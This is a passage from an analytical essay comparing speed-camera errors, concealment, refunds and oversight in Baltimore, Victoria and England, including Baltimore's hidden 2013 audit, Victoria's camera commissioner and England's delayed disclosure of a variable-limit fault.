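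The city received these findings in April 2013 and refused the council's requests to publish them. They became public on 22 January 2014, when *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) reported that the error rate was 40 times what officials had claimed. The article estimated that 70,000 drivers a year might have wrongly paid $2.8 million in fines.

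That estimate is rough because URS looked at fewer than half the cameras, over a short period, and gave each camera equal weight regardless of how many tickets it issued. With only about 26 tickets from each camera, the true rate at Loch Raven Boulevard could easily have been 40 or 75 per cent. A wrong reading also does not always mean a wrongful penalty, because a driver recorded at 60 mph in a 35 mph zone may really have been doing 50.

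On 23 January the Baltimore Mayor's Office, in its *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), called the audit "an inconclusive report" that contained no final conclusion about the programme's accuracy. It denied keeping the public uninformed, saying the city had quickly taken the cameras offline, voided wrong tickets and paid refunds. The mayor also said that URS was not "sufficiently qualified", according to an editorial in The Washington Times (2014). Yet that same month the city agreed to pay URS another $237,000 to monitor its cameras.

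The audit showed that the official error rate of a quarter of one per cent was too low, although it was inconclusive about the true rate. At the official rate, URS should have found two or three wrong tickets among its 933, but it found about 99. Officials could have withdrawn their figure in April 2013 without settling on a new one.

The claim that the city had already acted is partly true, since the cameras were off and nobody was getting new wrongful tickets. But in April the transport department had cited clerical mistakes under the new contractor. The following January, the mayor's spokesman said the city had closed the programme within a week of reviewing the audit because of "very high error rates". Both reasons may be genuine, but for nine months drivers who had paid Xerox tickets in 2012 heard only about the clerical mistakes.

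The city's lawyer, George Nilson, gave a different reason for the secrecy. He said that publishing the audit would breach a settlement with Xerox and expose the city to legal risk. Baltimore had paid Xerox $2.3 million to settle a dispute over unpaid bills, and both sides had agreed to keep their internal evaluations confidential. This explains why the city kept quiet in January 2014, but the city had chosen to sign the agreement without taking it to the spending board for approval.

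Refunds also fell far short of the estimated number of errors. The spokesman said that the city had "voided and refunded all erroneous tickets". By November 2012 it had voided about 6,000, and it promised to void or refund 350 more after Xerox's review. In 2013 it voided another 6,000 or so that drivers were appealing, giving up $300,000 in fines, according to Calvert and Broadwater. Even if all of these tickets were wrongful, they amount to less than a fifth of the estimated 70,000 errors, and the largest batch in 2013 helped only people who had appealed. Councilman Carl Stokes wanted the city to cancel every ticket and pay everyone back.

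The hidden audit gave drivers reason to doubt the city's honesty as well as its competence and motives. Once they had learned that the official error rate was wrong, they had little reason to believe the city's later assurances. Councilman Brandon Scott said that the city would have to work harder "to restore public trust", though this is a politician's judgement rather than a measurement. Some of the hostility predated the scandal. The ABA Journal mentions an arson attack on two mobile cameras in January 2012, ten months before the Sun's investigation.

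The inspector general reported in December 2014, after the police had refused interviews and Brekford had declined to cooperate. Three city departments gave him three different figures for camera revenue: $114 million, $107 million and $65 million. He also concluded that the mayor's former chief of staff had used his office to favour Xerox when the contract was awarded, but did not establish that the man gained from it. The mayor promised to adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

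The council's inquiry, published in June 2015, attributed the failure mainly to inexperience. One transport employee spent three months emailing his supervisor that he didn't know how to do the job and wanted his old one back, and the supervisor replied that he had nobody better. Calo and Citron warn about a similar problem. Jim Kraft, the councilman who led the inquiry, told The Real News that it had reached no finding on how widespread the errors were, so URS's 933 tickets remain the best estimate.

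### Maryland's reform law

The state legislature had failed to pass a reform bill on the last day of its 2013 session. It passed one on 3 April 2014, ten weeks after the audit leaked, with the support of local governments and the motorists' group AAA Mid-Atlantic, according to Conduit Street's *General Assembly Passes Speed Camera Reform Legislation* (2014). The leak probably helped, although supporters had been working on the bill for two years.

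The Maryland General Assembly's *Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014* widened the ban on payment by volume to cover any contractor that "in any manner" operates cameras or processes their tickets. The contractor's fee may not depend "on a per-ticket basis" on the number of tickets issued or paid, though this wording may still allow a fee that rises in steps with the volume of work. Local governments had until June 2017 to bring old contracts into line.

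The law also penalises contractors for errors. If more than 5 per cent of the cases that a contractor submits for review in a year are erroneous, it owes at least half the fine for each erroneous one, plus whatever the local government has refunded. On a $40 ticket that is at least $20, slightly more than Xerox used to earn from a paid one. The definition of an erroneous case includes a picture that shows a stopped vehicle, presumably with Doty in mind. But the threshold is generous, since a contractor can get one case in 25 wrong and owe nothing under this rule. By Xerox's own figures, the error rate of its system as a whole would have been below the threshold.

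Each local government must also name an official, usually called an ombudsman, to handle complaints. If a driver asks before the deadline for contesting a ticket, the ombudsman must review it and void it if it is erroneous. The ombudsman can't work for the contractor or have taken part in the original review, and must make written complaints and replies available to the public. This gives drivers a free way to be heard without going to court and makes errors easier to correct.

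It would have done little for most of the drivers in 2012, though. Someone who paid promptly and read about the faulty camera a year later would have missed the deadline. The ombudsman also works for the government that runs the cameras, unlike the independent commissioner that the Australian state of Victoria appointed. The law doesn't require a city to publish an audit, but it does require local governments to report each year how many tickets they voided as erroneous at each camera, and the state to publish the figures. That would make an error rate harder to hide if cities counted honestly.

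### The restart

Rawlings-Blake had said the cameras would stay off until the city could "vouch for" their accuracy. The council's inquiry recommended a smaller, properly staffed programme. City officials hoped to restart in early 2016, but the programme did not restart until 26 June 2017, more than four years after the shutdown.

The new programme began with ten portable cameras in school zones, warning signs at every site and 30 days of warnings before any fines, according to Baltimore City Department of Transportation's *Baltimore City's Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System Launches on June 26* (2017). The city also added a stage to the human review. After the contractor checked a case, a transport employee or police officer would check it again, and a different police officer would give final approval.

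Some of the companies in the restarted programme had worked on the old one. *Baltimore, Maryland Restarts Faulty Traffic Camera System*, also from TheNewspaper, reported that American Traffic Solutions got the speed cameras and Conduent, the new name of Xerox's ticketing business, got the red-light cameras. The contract for checking calibration went to MRA Digital, which had certified the faulty Xerox cameras as accurate. The city said that no other company could do the work for both contractors.

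The Baltimore Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System*, issued in December 2018, covered the first ten months. It found that one police officer had signed both the second and the third review of the same ticket. The transport department had kept no reports of erroneous cases, so it could not have known whether the contractor owed damages. The auditors couldn't judge the speed cameras' accuracy because the first calibration check took place in July 2018, after the audit period. The contract had provided for annual checks from July 2017.

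The department rejected the finding about error reports. It said its reviewers had rejected 24,226 cases and the ombudsman had found 11 more, which came to 2.9 per cent of 810,606. The auditors replied that the department had earlier told them it kept no such records, and that the ombudsman's cases were tickets already issued, while the law counts cases that the contractor submits. *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, TheNewspaper's account, wrongly treats all of these as issued tickets, when reviewers had stopped nearly all of them. The rejections are some evidence that the new review was doing more than the old one, but they don't show how many errors got past it.

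### Evidence since the relaunch

The programme has grown a great deal. In the year to June 2025 Baltimore had 157 speed cameras and issued 577,069 tickets, according to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems Annual Report FY 2025* (2025). The city reported that none of the tickets was erroneous.

Zero erroneous tickets would be an extraordinary record for the city. Baltimore County, which surrounds the city but has its own government, reported 116 out of 231,992, and at that rate the city would have had nearly 290. Charles County reported 1,095 out of 30,136. Many other places also reported zero, so the differences probably reflect how each place counts errors more than the quality of its cameras. The commission compiles the figures that local governments send it. The city could be right, but a reader who remembers "less than a quarter of one percent"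 would want someone else to check its figure.

The number of ombudsman cases is also hard to interpret. Eleven errors in the first ten months might mean that few drivers got wrongful tickets, or that few of those who did asked for a review. To tell which, it would help to know how many people complained and how many of them had never heard of the ombudsman.

Other official figures don't measure the cameras' accuracy. Baltimore City Department of Transportation's *Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System IMPACT* (2020) reports 23 per cent fewer traffic deaths in 2018 than in 2017, but comparing two years can't isolate the effect of the cameras. The city also hired the engineering firm Mead & Hunt to find out whether the drivers ticketed in the first half of 2023 lived near the cameras or came from elsewhere, which matters for the fair distribution of fines.

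None of these figures measures whether residents trust the cameras more than in 2014. The growth from ten cameras to 157 shows that city leaders felt able to expand the programme, and drivers may have accepted it or just got used to it. A survey that asked the same questions in Baltimore and in a similar city without a scandal would help measure trust, but without answers from before 2012 it could not show how much trust the city had lost.

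The accuracy question would be easier to settle, because every ticket still has to include two time-stamped images with a fixed object in view. An outside firm could repeat URS's test on a thousand recent tickets, and the city could publish the result, whatever it was.

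## Victoria: refunds, then an independent camera commissioner

Baltimore switched its cameras off for four years, while the Australian state of Victoria has run a large programme since the 1980s, with some long interruptions. Victoria's cameras issued about 1.3 million fines in the year to June 2010. The state has tried more remedies than Baltimore, including mass refunds, a second speed measurement for every car and, from 2012, an independent commissioner to investigate complaints.

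### The Western Ring Road refunds

In July 2003 the owner of a small 1970s car, a Datsun 120Y, was fined for driving at 158 km/h on Melbourne's Western Ring Road. A test later showed that the car could reach only about 117 km/h. As with Daniel Doty's stopped car, people could see that the reading was wrong without understanding the camera. Yet Victoria Police took 105 days to announce accuracy tests, according to the motoring news site GoAuto (2003). By then another camera had recorded a truck doing 174 km/h uphill in a tunnel. In November a third faulty camera was found, and the authorities stopped processing fines.

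The state's Department of Justice hired a testing company, SGS, which blamed poor installation and inadequate maintenance. The government refunded about 90,000 fines, totalling A$13.7 million or roughly A$150 each, and paid another A$6 million in compensation, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Making travel safer* (2006). Many of those 90,000 drivers had probably been speeding, because only some of the readings were wrong. But refunding everyone also reached wrongly fined drivers who had paid without complaint, a group that Baltimore's refunds mostly missed. English authorities have also cancelled many fines because a few were wrong.

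In May 2004 the government ordered an inquiry by Ches Baragwanath, a former state auditor-general, who finished it that August. He found that nobody was clearly accountable for the cameras, and that officials had supervised the contractor too little and reacted slowly to warning signs. Baltimore's official inquiries reached similar conclusions about its programme, but took much longer to appear.

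The main technical remedy was a second speed measurement. Fixed cameras, except those that measure average speed, now measure each car's speed with two independently designed devices. If the two results differ by more than 2 km/h, the driver gets no fine. In a 100 km/h zone, for example, a driver recorded at 113 km/h by one device and 116 km/h by the other gets no fine, although both readings are over the limit.

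At first the system rejected many detections, about half of them in 2005, usually because the second device had missed the car altogether. Fewer than 3 per cent failed because the two speeds disagreed. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office worried about the number of speeding drivers who escaped, but was confident that the system would not fine people because of a false reading. Having just refunded 90,000 fines, the programme had good reason to miss some speeding drivers in order to avoid wrongful fines, since a speeding driver who is not fined is unlikely to complain.

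A second sensor can't detect that a camera is set to the wrong speed limit, though. In October 2005 the operator of a mobile camera found too much sun glare at his assigned spot, so he set up on the other side of the road. The limit there was 80 km/h, but he left the camera set to 70, and 41 drivers received fines that the police later withdrew. In 2004 and 2005 police recalled 1,130 fines, about 0.09 per cent of those from mobile cameras, after 13 mistakes by operators.

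### Nine wrong fines on the Hume Freeway

The Hume Freeway's average-speed cameras had no second measurement. On 14 October 2010, a police officer went to serve a notice impounding a car for extreme speeding and came back doubting that its driver had committed the offence. The Motor Report's *Victoria's Hume Cameras Remain Off, NSW Speed Zones Under Review* describes what is apparently the same case, in which the cameras recorded a woman's Mazda2, a small car, at 154 km/h in a 110 zone.

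Computer clocks drift, so the cameras corrected theirs from time to time. If a car passed during a correction, the system could calculate too short a travel time and therefore too high a speed. To turn a true 110 km/h into 154, the correction would have to remove two-sevenths of the travel time. The software should have discarded any reading taken during a correction, but a programming error caused it to keep a few.

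The authorities switched the cameras off the next day, a Friday, and the Department of Justice finished its first review by Monday morning. Its staff looked for fines issued close to a clock correction, then checked the photographs, in which a very fast car should appear further into the frame. They found nine wrongful penalties. They then checked all of the roughly 68,000 fines issued since the system began in 2007 and found no others, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Road Safety Camera Program* (2011).

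The state withdrew only those nine fines, and a government spokesman said the remaining motorists would get no refund (Zivkusic, 2010, *Govt pledges action on faulty speed cameras*). Refusing further refunds was defensible because the department knew what had caused the error and could identify each affected driver. Deloitte reviewed the system for about A$130,000 and found no further errors. A fine on the camera company, Redflex, covered most of the cost of the review.

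The error rate was about one in 7,500, far lower than the rate of nearly one in 400 that Baltimore's officials had cited to reassure people. The police still kept the cameras off for almost two years, until August 2012, according to the state's *Road Safety Camera Network* (2025). Ken Lay, a senior police officer, said of the nine fines at the time, "That is nine too many," according to The Motor Report's *Vic Police Shut Down Point-To-Point Cameras On Hume Freeway Over New Fault*. The auditors thought the fines had eroded public confidence, but they relied on media coverage, public submissions and general surveys, which can't separate the effect of this fault from that of older grievances.

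### The commissioner's office

The auditors concluded in August 2011 that the cameras were accurate and made roads safer, but that persistent public concern had put the programme's legitimacy at risk. Parliament then passed the Road Safety Camera Commissioner Act 2011. The first commissioner, Gordon Lewis, wrote in an annual report that the Act "acknowledges the public's distrust" of the cameras' accuracy and the fairness of their placement. After five months in office, he had seen no evidence of a malfunction.

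The government appointed the commissioner, who took complaints from the public, checked the quality of the system and investigated problems, sometimes at the police minister's request. He published his investigations and reported to Parliament every year. His mission was to enhance community confidence in the cameras, according to the Victorian Government's *Road safety camera system oversight*. That mission could conflict with his investigations, because an honest finding may reduce confidence. Two of the four commissioners held the Australian Police Medal. One of them, Neville Taylor, was an acting assistant commissioner of police in 2011 and urged doubters to read the audit that had cleared the cameras, according to CarAdvice's *Vic Government*.

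The commissioner could only recommend that the police cancel a fine, not cancel it himself. His influence is clearest in two cases where the cameras had worked correctly.

On 30 June 2013 a camera at Keilor Park Drive, again on the Western Ring Road, caught 991 speeding offences in 73 minutes after road workers lowered the limit to 40 km/h. A driver complained on Melbourne radio station 3AW on 26 July, according to the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Investigation into 991 infringement notices at Keilor Park Drive Bridge*. Lewis found that the camera was accurate but that too few signs had warned drivers of the change. He recommended that police replace the fines with official warnings, and they did. The office announced the result on 7 August, 12 days after the broadcast.

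*Victoria Police to withdraw 20 truck fines* (Zivkusic-Aftasi, 2013) reports that the commissioner received about 50 complaints, so roughly one complaint led to relief for 20 drivers. Maryland's ombudsman works on a much smaller scale, reviewing a ticket when its recipient asks. Because cameras tend to repeat the same mistake, an office that can investigate a site is better suited to them than one that reviews single tickets.

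The second case was in Frankston, south-east of Melbourne, where officials cut the limit at a junction from 60 to 40 km/h in October 2021 and switched on a camera to enforce it the following April. After complaints about the limit and its signs, Taylor recommended that police waive the fines of everyone who had not exceeded 60. Bayside News' *Fines from Frankston's notorious speed camera waived* (2022) reported that he also wanted to waive the multiple fines some drivers had collected before their first notice arrived. The second proposal deals with one of the problems Helen Wells's English drivers had with cameras. An officer at the roadside tells a driver about the offence immediately, but a driver who hears by post may repeat the same mistake every morning for two weeks.

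Police withdrew the fines issued between 15 April and 16 June 2022 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and said they might still enforce the rest. The Keilor and Frankston drivers had exceeded the legal limit, but police withdrew their fines because the commissioner thought it unfair to punish drivers misled by the road layout or signs. No accuracy test would have led to that result. This is probably the best argument for having a commissioner as well as certified equipment, although nobody knows what police would have done without a commissioner, and in 2005 they had withdrawn faulty fines on their own initiative.

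The office was slower to check whether anyone had followed its advice. In early 2020 it began to review earlier commissioners' recommendations. It counted 102, of which 64 needed following up, and then set up a system to monitor them (Road Safety Camera Commissioner, 2021).

### The 2017 virus

On 6 June 2017 Redflex noticed that 20 camera systems on the Hume had crashed. The cause was WannaCry, a program that spreads between computers, locks their files and demands a ransom. A contractor had accidentally brought it into the camera network, on an infected USB stick according to 3AW's *Fines from infected cameras set to stand*. The Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Interim report into road safety camera virus infection* explains that Redflex's engineers had trouble finding it because the infected computers seemed normal while their attacks crashed other computers.

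The police minister, Lisa Neville, learned from the 3AW radio presenter Neil Mitchell that the virus had struck 55 cameras. Her department confirmed this only when she asked. On 22 June she asked the second commissioner, John Voyage, to investigate. The next day police cancelled 590 fines that the infected cameras had produced since 6 June, iTnews' *Vic Police cancels 590 road fines after WannaCry infection* reported. The count of infected cameras later rose to 110 of 280, and police held back about 55,000 more fines while they waited for an answer.

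Voyage delivered an interim report two weeks later. He found no evidence that the virus had affected the fines or the devices that measure speed, and the part of the virus that locks files had not run. He praised the police for their caution. Doug Fryer, an assistant commissioner of police, then ordered his staff to reissue about 590 cancelled fines and the 55,000 suspended ones. webBikeWorld's *Fines issued despite camera virus* quotes him conceding, "People may say it's unfair." Wayne Carruthers, a motorcycle campaigner, objected that police were going ahead without any independent investigation. Voyage had investigated, but only briefly, and his final report did not appear until May 2018.

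As far as anyone knows, the virus produced no wrongful penalties. It made the authorities look less competent, and perhaps less open, because the minister responsible learned of it from the radio more than two weeks after the first crashes. Voyage could do little about that, but he could tell drivers whether their fines were correct faster than a court could, and with more credibility than Redflex or the police, who each had something to defend. The police made his task harder by cancelling the first fines outright. Drivers whose fines are cancelled and then reinstated may well feel cheated, even if they were speeding. Suspending the first fines, as the police did with the later ones, would have protected innocent drivers just as well.

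The government accepted all of Voyage's recommendations on better security and clearer management. The Premier of Victoria's *Strengthening Victoria's Road Safety Camera Network* (2018) told motorists they could "continue to have confidence" in the cameras. When the commissioner's office reviewed its old recommendations two years later, 30 of the 64 that needed follow-up came from the virus report. Some of those 30 may have been nearly finished, but people outside the government could not tell whether it had carried them out until long after it accepted them.

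Outsiders found most of these problems. The Datsun's owner, a police officer at a driver's door, a radio presenter and a man who rang a radio station all raised concerns before any regulator did. The commissioner was more useful for investigating problems than for detecting them.

### The end of the office

Taylor's term ended on 31 October 2025, and the government did not replace him. Zachariah reports in *Speed camera commissioner role axed by Victorian Government* that the government then announced it would abolish the office in a round of cuts to public bodies meant to "streamline governance", and said the bodies it was closing had achieved their original intent. Parliament repealed the Act in March 2026.

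The Department of Justice and Community Safety, which manages the cameras, now also investigates drivers' complaints about them, including any like the one at Keilor Park Drive. It has promised independent reviews of the cameras' performance, which may be technically as good as any the commissioner did. But having the same department run the cameras and investigate complaints is worrying, because in Baltimore the officials who ran the cameras also decided for nine months what the public could know about them.

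### Did confidence recover?

The commissioner's original purpose was to increase public confidence, and there is very little evidence on whether he did. In a 2009 survey for the federal transport department, 59 per cent of Victorians said that speeding fines were mainly meant to raise revenue. In 2010 the Transport Accident Commission, the state's road injury insurer, found that 69 per cent agreed that speed cameras were more about revenue than road safety. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office cites both figures, but they aren't directly comparable because one question was about fines and the other about cameras. Both surveys came after the Western Ring Road failure and before the commissioner took office, so they can't show how much of the suspicion the failure caused or whether he reduced it.

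The state says that an independent research organisation regularly surveys what people think of the cameras, but its account of the commissioner's history gives no results. Answers to a single question asked repeatedly since 2010 would be the most useful evidence of how opinion has changed, though they could not separate the commissioner's effect from that of publicity campaigns, new cameras or rising fines.

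Other figures are poor measures of trust. Drivers can ask the police to review a fine and replace it with an official warning. Police did this for 50,342 camera fines in 2010–11, or just under 4 per cent of the number issued the year before. In 2024–25 the rate for road fines was 4.1 per cent, according to *The Speed Camera Report* (2026) on Benny's Reports, a personal website that uses official data. The similarity is weak evidence about trust, because police give these warnings largely as leniency to drivers who did speed. The number of requests would be more informative than the number granted. Complaints to a commissioner are ambiguous too, since people may complain more when they think somebody will listen.

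The police and ministers acted on the commissioner's findings, and after 2012 the state had no accuracy failure like that of 2003. But the lack of failures may be due mostly to the second speed measurement, introduced eight years before the office opened. The claims that confidence had recovered came from people with an interest in its recovery. In 2011 the police minister, Peter Ryan, said that the Deloitte report on the Hume cameras was helping to restore confidence, and later that the auditors had "quashed" the idea that cameras were revenue raisers, as Bikesales' *Audit supports road safety cameras* reported. Some members of his government had suggested the same idea while in opposition, according to Echo Education's *Are speed cameras effective?* (2011).

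The auditors had good evidence against the idea that the cameras were there to raise revenue. Officials chose sites by crash risk, and police fined drivers only well above the legal tolerance, which cost the state money. When cameras caught the same car several times in a short period for minor speeding, police usually issued only one fine. Camera fines brought in A$211 million in 2009–10, about half of one per cent of general government revenue. But auditors had reached much the same conclusion in 2006, and four years later most Victorians surveyed still disagreed with it.

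Some of them may not have heard the evidence, as the auditors thought. But the evidence also covers a narrower question than the one drivers ask. Cabinet papers can show that officials did not place cameras to make money, but not that a government would willingly give the money up. The commissioners' findings about road signs and the virus could not settle that either, though their success in persuading the police to refund fines from accurate cameras was at least relevant.

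In its 2005–06 budget, the government had tried to answer the suspicion by promising that all speed and red-light camera fines would go into a fund for better roads. The auditors found that the government had cut the road agency's ordinary funding by the same amount, so the promise added nothing to spending on road safety.

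## England's motorway cameras: late disclosure and withdrawal

In England, 154 cameras measured speed correctly but sometimes compared it with the wrong limit, whereas cameras in Baltimore and on Melbourne's ring road measured speed incorrectly. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, received its first warning in January 2025. The public heard about the fault in mid-December, and a minister then told Parliament that the government had deliberately held back the news to protect confidence in the cameras. In November 2026 the Home Office decided to withdraw the cameras' legal approval.

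### A correct speed and the wrong limit

On England's busiest motorways, electronic signs above the lanes lower the speed limit when traffic builds up and raise it afterwards. A camera can enforce such a limit only if it has an accurate record of what the sign showed when the car passed. In 2019 National Highways began upgrading its HADECS3X cameras. The Independent reported that some of the upgraded cameras at times lagged about ten seconds behind the signs.

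According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's article *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, drivers should get a ten-second grace period after a speed limit changes before the cameras activate. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament on 16 December 2025, junior transport minister Simon Lightwood described two ways this went wrong.

One error happens when a limit goes up. If a sign changes from 40 to 50 mph and a driver passes it at 48, he is within the limit, but a camera still using the old limit records an offence. The other happens when a limit comes down. If a sign drops from 60 to 40 just as a driver reaches it at 58, a ten-second grace period gives him about 260 metres to slow down without braking hard. A camera that skips the grace period can catch him before he has had time to respond.

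The safeguards in the earlier cases would probably have missed both errors. Victoria's second speed measurement would have agreed with the first, and Baltimore's time-stamped pictures would have confirmed the speed. English police examine the evidence before they decide on a penalty, but an officer could have spotted this fault only by knowing, to the second, when the sign changed.

The errors were also thinly spread. National Highways counted about 2,650 between 2021 and 2025, or roughly 17 per camera, about one every three months. Unlike the drivers caught by one bad camera in Baltimore, an English driver who was wrongly penalised had nobody to compare notes with and may well have concluded that he had misread the sign.

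He would have needed National Highways' records to be sure. On the day of Lightwood's statement, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, ruled on a request for records of this kind. Someone had asked how the signs and cameras were operating at one place on the A1 on a particular date and time, and ICO's *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025) upheld the company's refusal on law-enforcement grounds. The ICO's summary does not link the request to the fault. A defendant in court has other ways to get evidence, but few people go to court over a speeding fine.

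### From the first warning to the announcement

On 10 September 2025 National Highways told the Department for Transport about a fault on the M5, which had emerged after someone challenged a speeding offence. The company began checking other sites, and on 13 October ministers heard that the problem was national. On 17 October National Highways told its camera supplier to stop sending data from the variable-limit cameras to the police.

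Ministers have been unclear about when they knew. Lightwood wrote that he acted as soon as he heard of the issue on 13 October, although he wrote in the same statement that ministers were informed in September. He later said that the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, had been briefed in September (Parallel Parliament, *Motorways*, 2026). In the House of Lords, Lord Scriven complained that the department had heard only in September, six years after the upgrade, and the transport minister Lord Hendy replied that he thought it was October (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The ministers were probably counting from the day they learned the scale of the problem, but the mistake is still awkward in a case of late disclosure.

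The delay before October did some harm. From the start of 2021 to mid-October 2025, the cameras made about one and a half errors a day. If that rate was steady, they made around 400 errors between the January warning and the day the data stopped, including about 55 in the 37 days after the department first heard of the problem. Not all of them led to a penalty. The numbers are small, but these errors happened after someone in authority had been told that something was wrong.

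National Highways announced the fault and apologised on 15 December, 59 days after the data stopped. Its press release was titled *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025).

### What the error rate leaves out

The 2,650 wrong activations were 0.044 per cent of about 6 million, or roughly one in 2,260. Lightwood rounded this up to "fewer than 0.1%". The government's guidance to drivers, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, puts wrong activations at fewer than two a day. These figures are better than any Baltimore's officials offered, because National Highways went through the data to get the two counts and published both.

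But police don't pursue every activation, so fewer than 2,650 people were wrongly punished, as Lightwood and Hendy both pointed out without saying how many. Far fewer than 6 million people were rightly punished, for the same reason. The share of penalties that were wrong could therefore be lower than 0.044 per cent or much higher. It may be higher because a driver recorded at 58 mph just after the limit drops to 40 appears to be 18 mph over it, and police are more likely to pursue that than a marginal case. If they acted on half of the wrong activations but only a tenth of all activations (both proportions are invented), about 0.22 per cent of the penalties would have been wrong.

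The average also combines activations just after a limit change with the larger number that happen when the limit has been stable for some time, which this fault can't affect. If each sign changed 20 times a day and each change left a ten-second window for errors, the windows would add up to 200 seconds, or 0.23 per cent of the day. If activations were spread evenly, about 14,000 of the 6 million would fall inside a window, and 2,650 errors would be nearly one in five of them. Nobody has published the real figures, but a driver caught just after a change would want to know the error rate in that window, and the average is a poor guide to it.

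Ministers also often pointed out that the cameras covered only 0.2 per cent of England's roads, a figure based on all roads, including country lanes. According to Winn Solicitors (2025), another law firm, the fault affected 154 of about 400 motorway cameras, or more than a third.

### Why police dropped sound cases as well

*Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that by January 2026 police had cancelled more than 36,000 speed awareness courses, as well as thousands of penalties and court cases. That is nearly 14 cancelled courses for each known error.

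The comparison understates how far the police went, because the errors had built up over almost five years, while the courses belonged to cases still in progress. If 0.044 per cent of those 36,000 cases were wrong, about 16 drivers were wrongly accused. Even at ten times that rate, the number would be about 160. Nearly all the others were probably speeding, so their penalties were, in the terms used for Baltimore, invalid but not wrongful.

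The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, told them to cancel all cases in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Lightwood said that the council acted independently of the government. His statement does not give the council's reason, but it may have been legal. Courts could no longer presume that a camera of this model had been working properly, because there was now evidence against all of them. To prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular case was sound, a prosecutor would have had to rely on an analysis by National Highways, whose equipment was at fault and which had needed nine months to work out the extent of the problem. Drivers on the forum MoneySavingExpert (2025) quoted a BBC report that forces had stopped issuing fines from variable cameras until they were confident that the cameras were accurate.

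After the 2017 virus, Victoria held about 55,000 fines while the commissioner checked them, and reissued them when he found nothing wrong. If the English police had done the same, they would have lost most of their cases anyway, because prosecutors normally have only six months to begin a speeding case and the cameras still had no working fix a year later. Drivers would also have faced months of uncertainty.

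The cancellations create unfairness. If the same camera caught two drivers speeding on the same day in August, the one who paid at once seems to keep his points, unless National Highways' data shows that his reading was wrong, while the one who booked a course for November has no penalty. Victoria avoided this in 2004 by refunding everyone. Refunding every English penalty since 2021 would have been far more expensive and would have cleared a great many people who really were speeding. Ireland had a smaller correction to make in 2026, when faults in two cameras invalidated more than 2,700 offences, Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG*.

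### Redress

Lightwood promised to give refunds, remove points and take steps to correct any wrongful prosecutions. National Highways gave its data to the police, who were to contact the drivers, starting with the most serious cases. The guidance told drivers who thought they had been affected to wait.

Baltimore's refunds mostly went to people who had complained. The English scheme should also reach those who paid without complaining, which is an improvement. But it depends on National Highways' list being complete, and the advice to wait does not help a driver who is sure he was wronged but isn't on the list. Lightwood told the company to extend its search back to 2019, when the upgrade began.

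A refund doesn't cover all the losses a wrongful penalty can cause. Visavadia reported that an extremely small number of drivers had wrongly lost their licences. In the Lords, Lord Young asked about people who had then lost their jobs, and Hendy replied that they could send National Highways evidence of their costs. Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, raised the more common problem of higher insurance premiums. Points push premiums up, but insurers often won't say by how much. Hendy suggested that drivers could compare one year's premium with the next, if only the points had changed.

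That is a lot to ask of someone who was wrongly accused. Premiums rise for many reasons, and the insurer is the one who knows them. When asked whether the government would contact insurers on drivers' behalf, Lightwood said police would tell drivers how to approach National Highways, according to Parallel Parliament's *Speed Limits* (2026). A flat payment would be simpler. Even if all 2,650 activations had led to penalties, paying £200 for each would cost £530,000.

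Two days after the announcement, Louise Collins, director at Transport Focus, the official watchdog for transport users, set a sensible standard. She said that when things go wrong, public services should admit it, apologise and put things right, and that redress should be simple to claim (Transport Focus, 2025). She was pleased to see this happening. The apology was prompt once the announcement came, but the admission had taken eleven months.

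### The decision to wait

Lightwood said the government had kept quiet between October and December so as "not to undermine public confidence in enforcement and risk impacting driver behaviour". After a safety assessment by National Highways, ministers had decided to wait until they had an approved fix ready to use.

The argument for delaying disclosure is serious. The data had stopped on 17 October, so waiting would not cause any more wrongful penalties from these cameras. An announcement would have told drivers on 440 miles of busy road that the cameras couldn't catch them. If that had led to even one fatal crash, most people would think a two-month wait for a refund was the smaller harm.

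The wait was not a small harm, though, for drivers who had wrongly lost their licences. Police could have written to the banned drivers first, without a press release. The news might have leaked, but ministers would then have been defending a delay of only days.

The fix was not ready either. In December National Highways had a "data check", as Highways Magazine described it, which it said would prevent wrong prosecutions, but it was still discussing with the police how to introduce it. At the end of January 2026 Lightwood could give no date, according to Parallel Parliament. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Justin Madders, by then the roads minister, told an MP that a solution was "undergoing thorough testing". The public therefore knew for eleven months that the cameras were idle. Ministers had hoped to avoid this by keeping quiet, which delayed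 disclosure by two months.

Ministers could not have been sure of that in October 2025, but they asked people to accept the delay based on a safety assessment that outsiders could not read. Lightwood told an MP in March 2026 that National Highways doesn't routinely publish these assessments, according to Parallel Parliament.

The argument about confidence is weaker than the one about safety. Drivers who trust a camera because nobody has told them about its fault are mistaken, and a fall in perceived legitimacy would correct that mistake. Concealment also has a lasting effect, because once a government has said that it holds back bad news about cameras to protect confidence in them, drivers have less reason to feel reassured when they hear nothing. They also have less reason to believe statements like the department's in December that "only motorists who break the rules will be penalised",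 quoted in a story that Newswav reposted as *Thousands of speeding fines could be cancelled after ‘technical issue’*.

Lightwood deserves some credit for giving Parliament the dates and the real reason himself, whereas Baltimore's audit came out only through a leak. Still, Victoria's police had switched off the Hume Freeway cameras the day after they suspected a fault, and talked about it publicly.

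### What nobody seems to have measured

Both parts of the ministers' reasoning could be tested, but there seem to be no published polls comparing drivers' confidence in the cameras before and after December 2025, and no published figures on whether traffic sped up at the affected sites.

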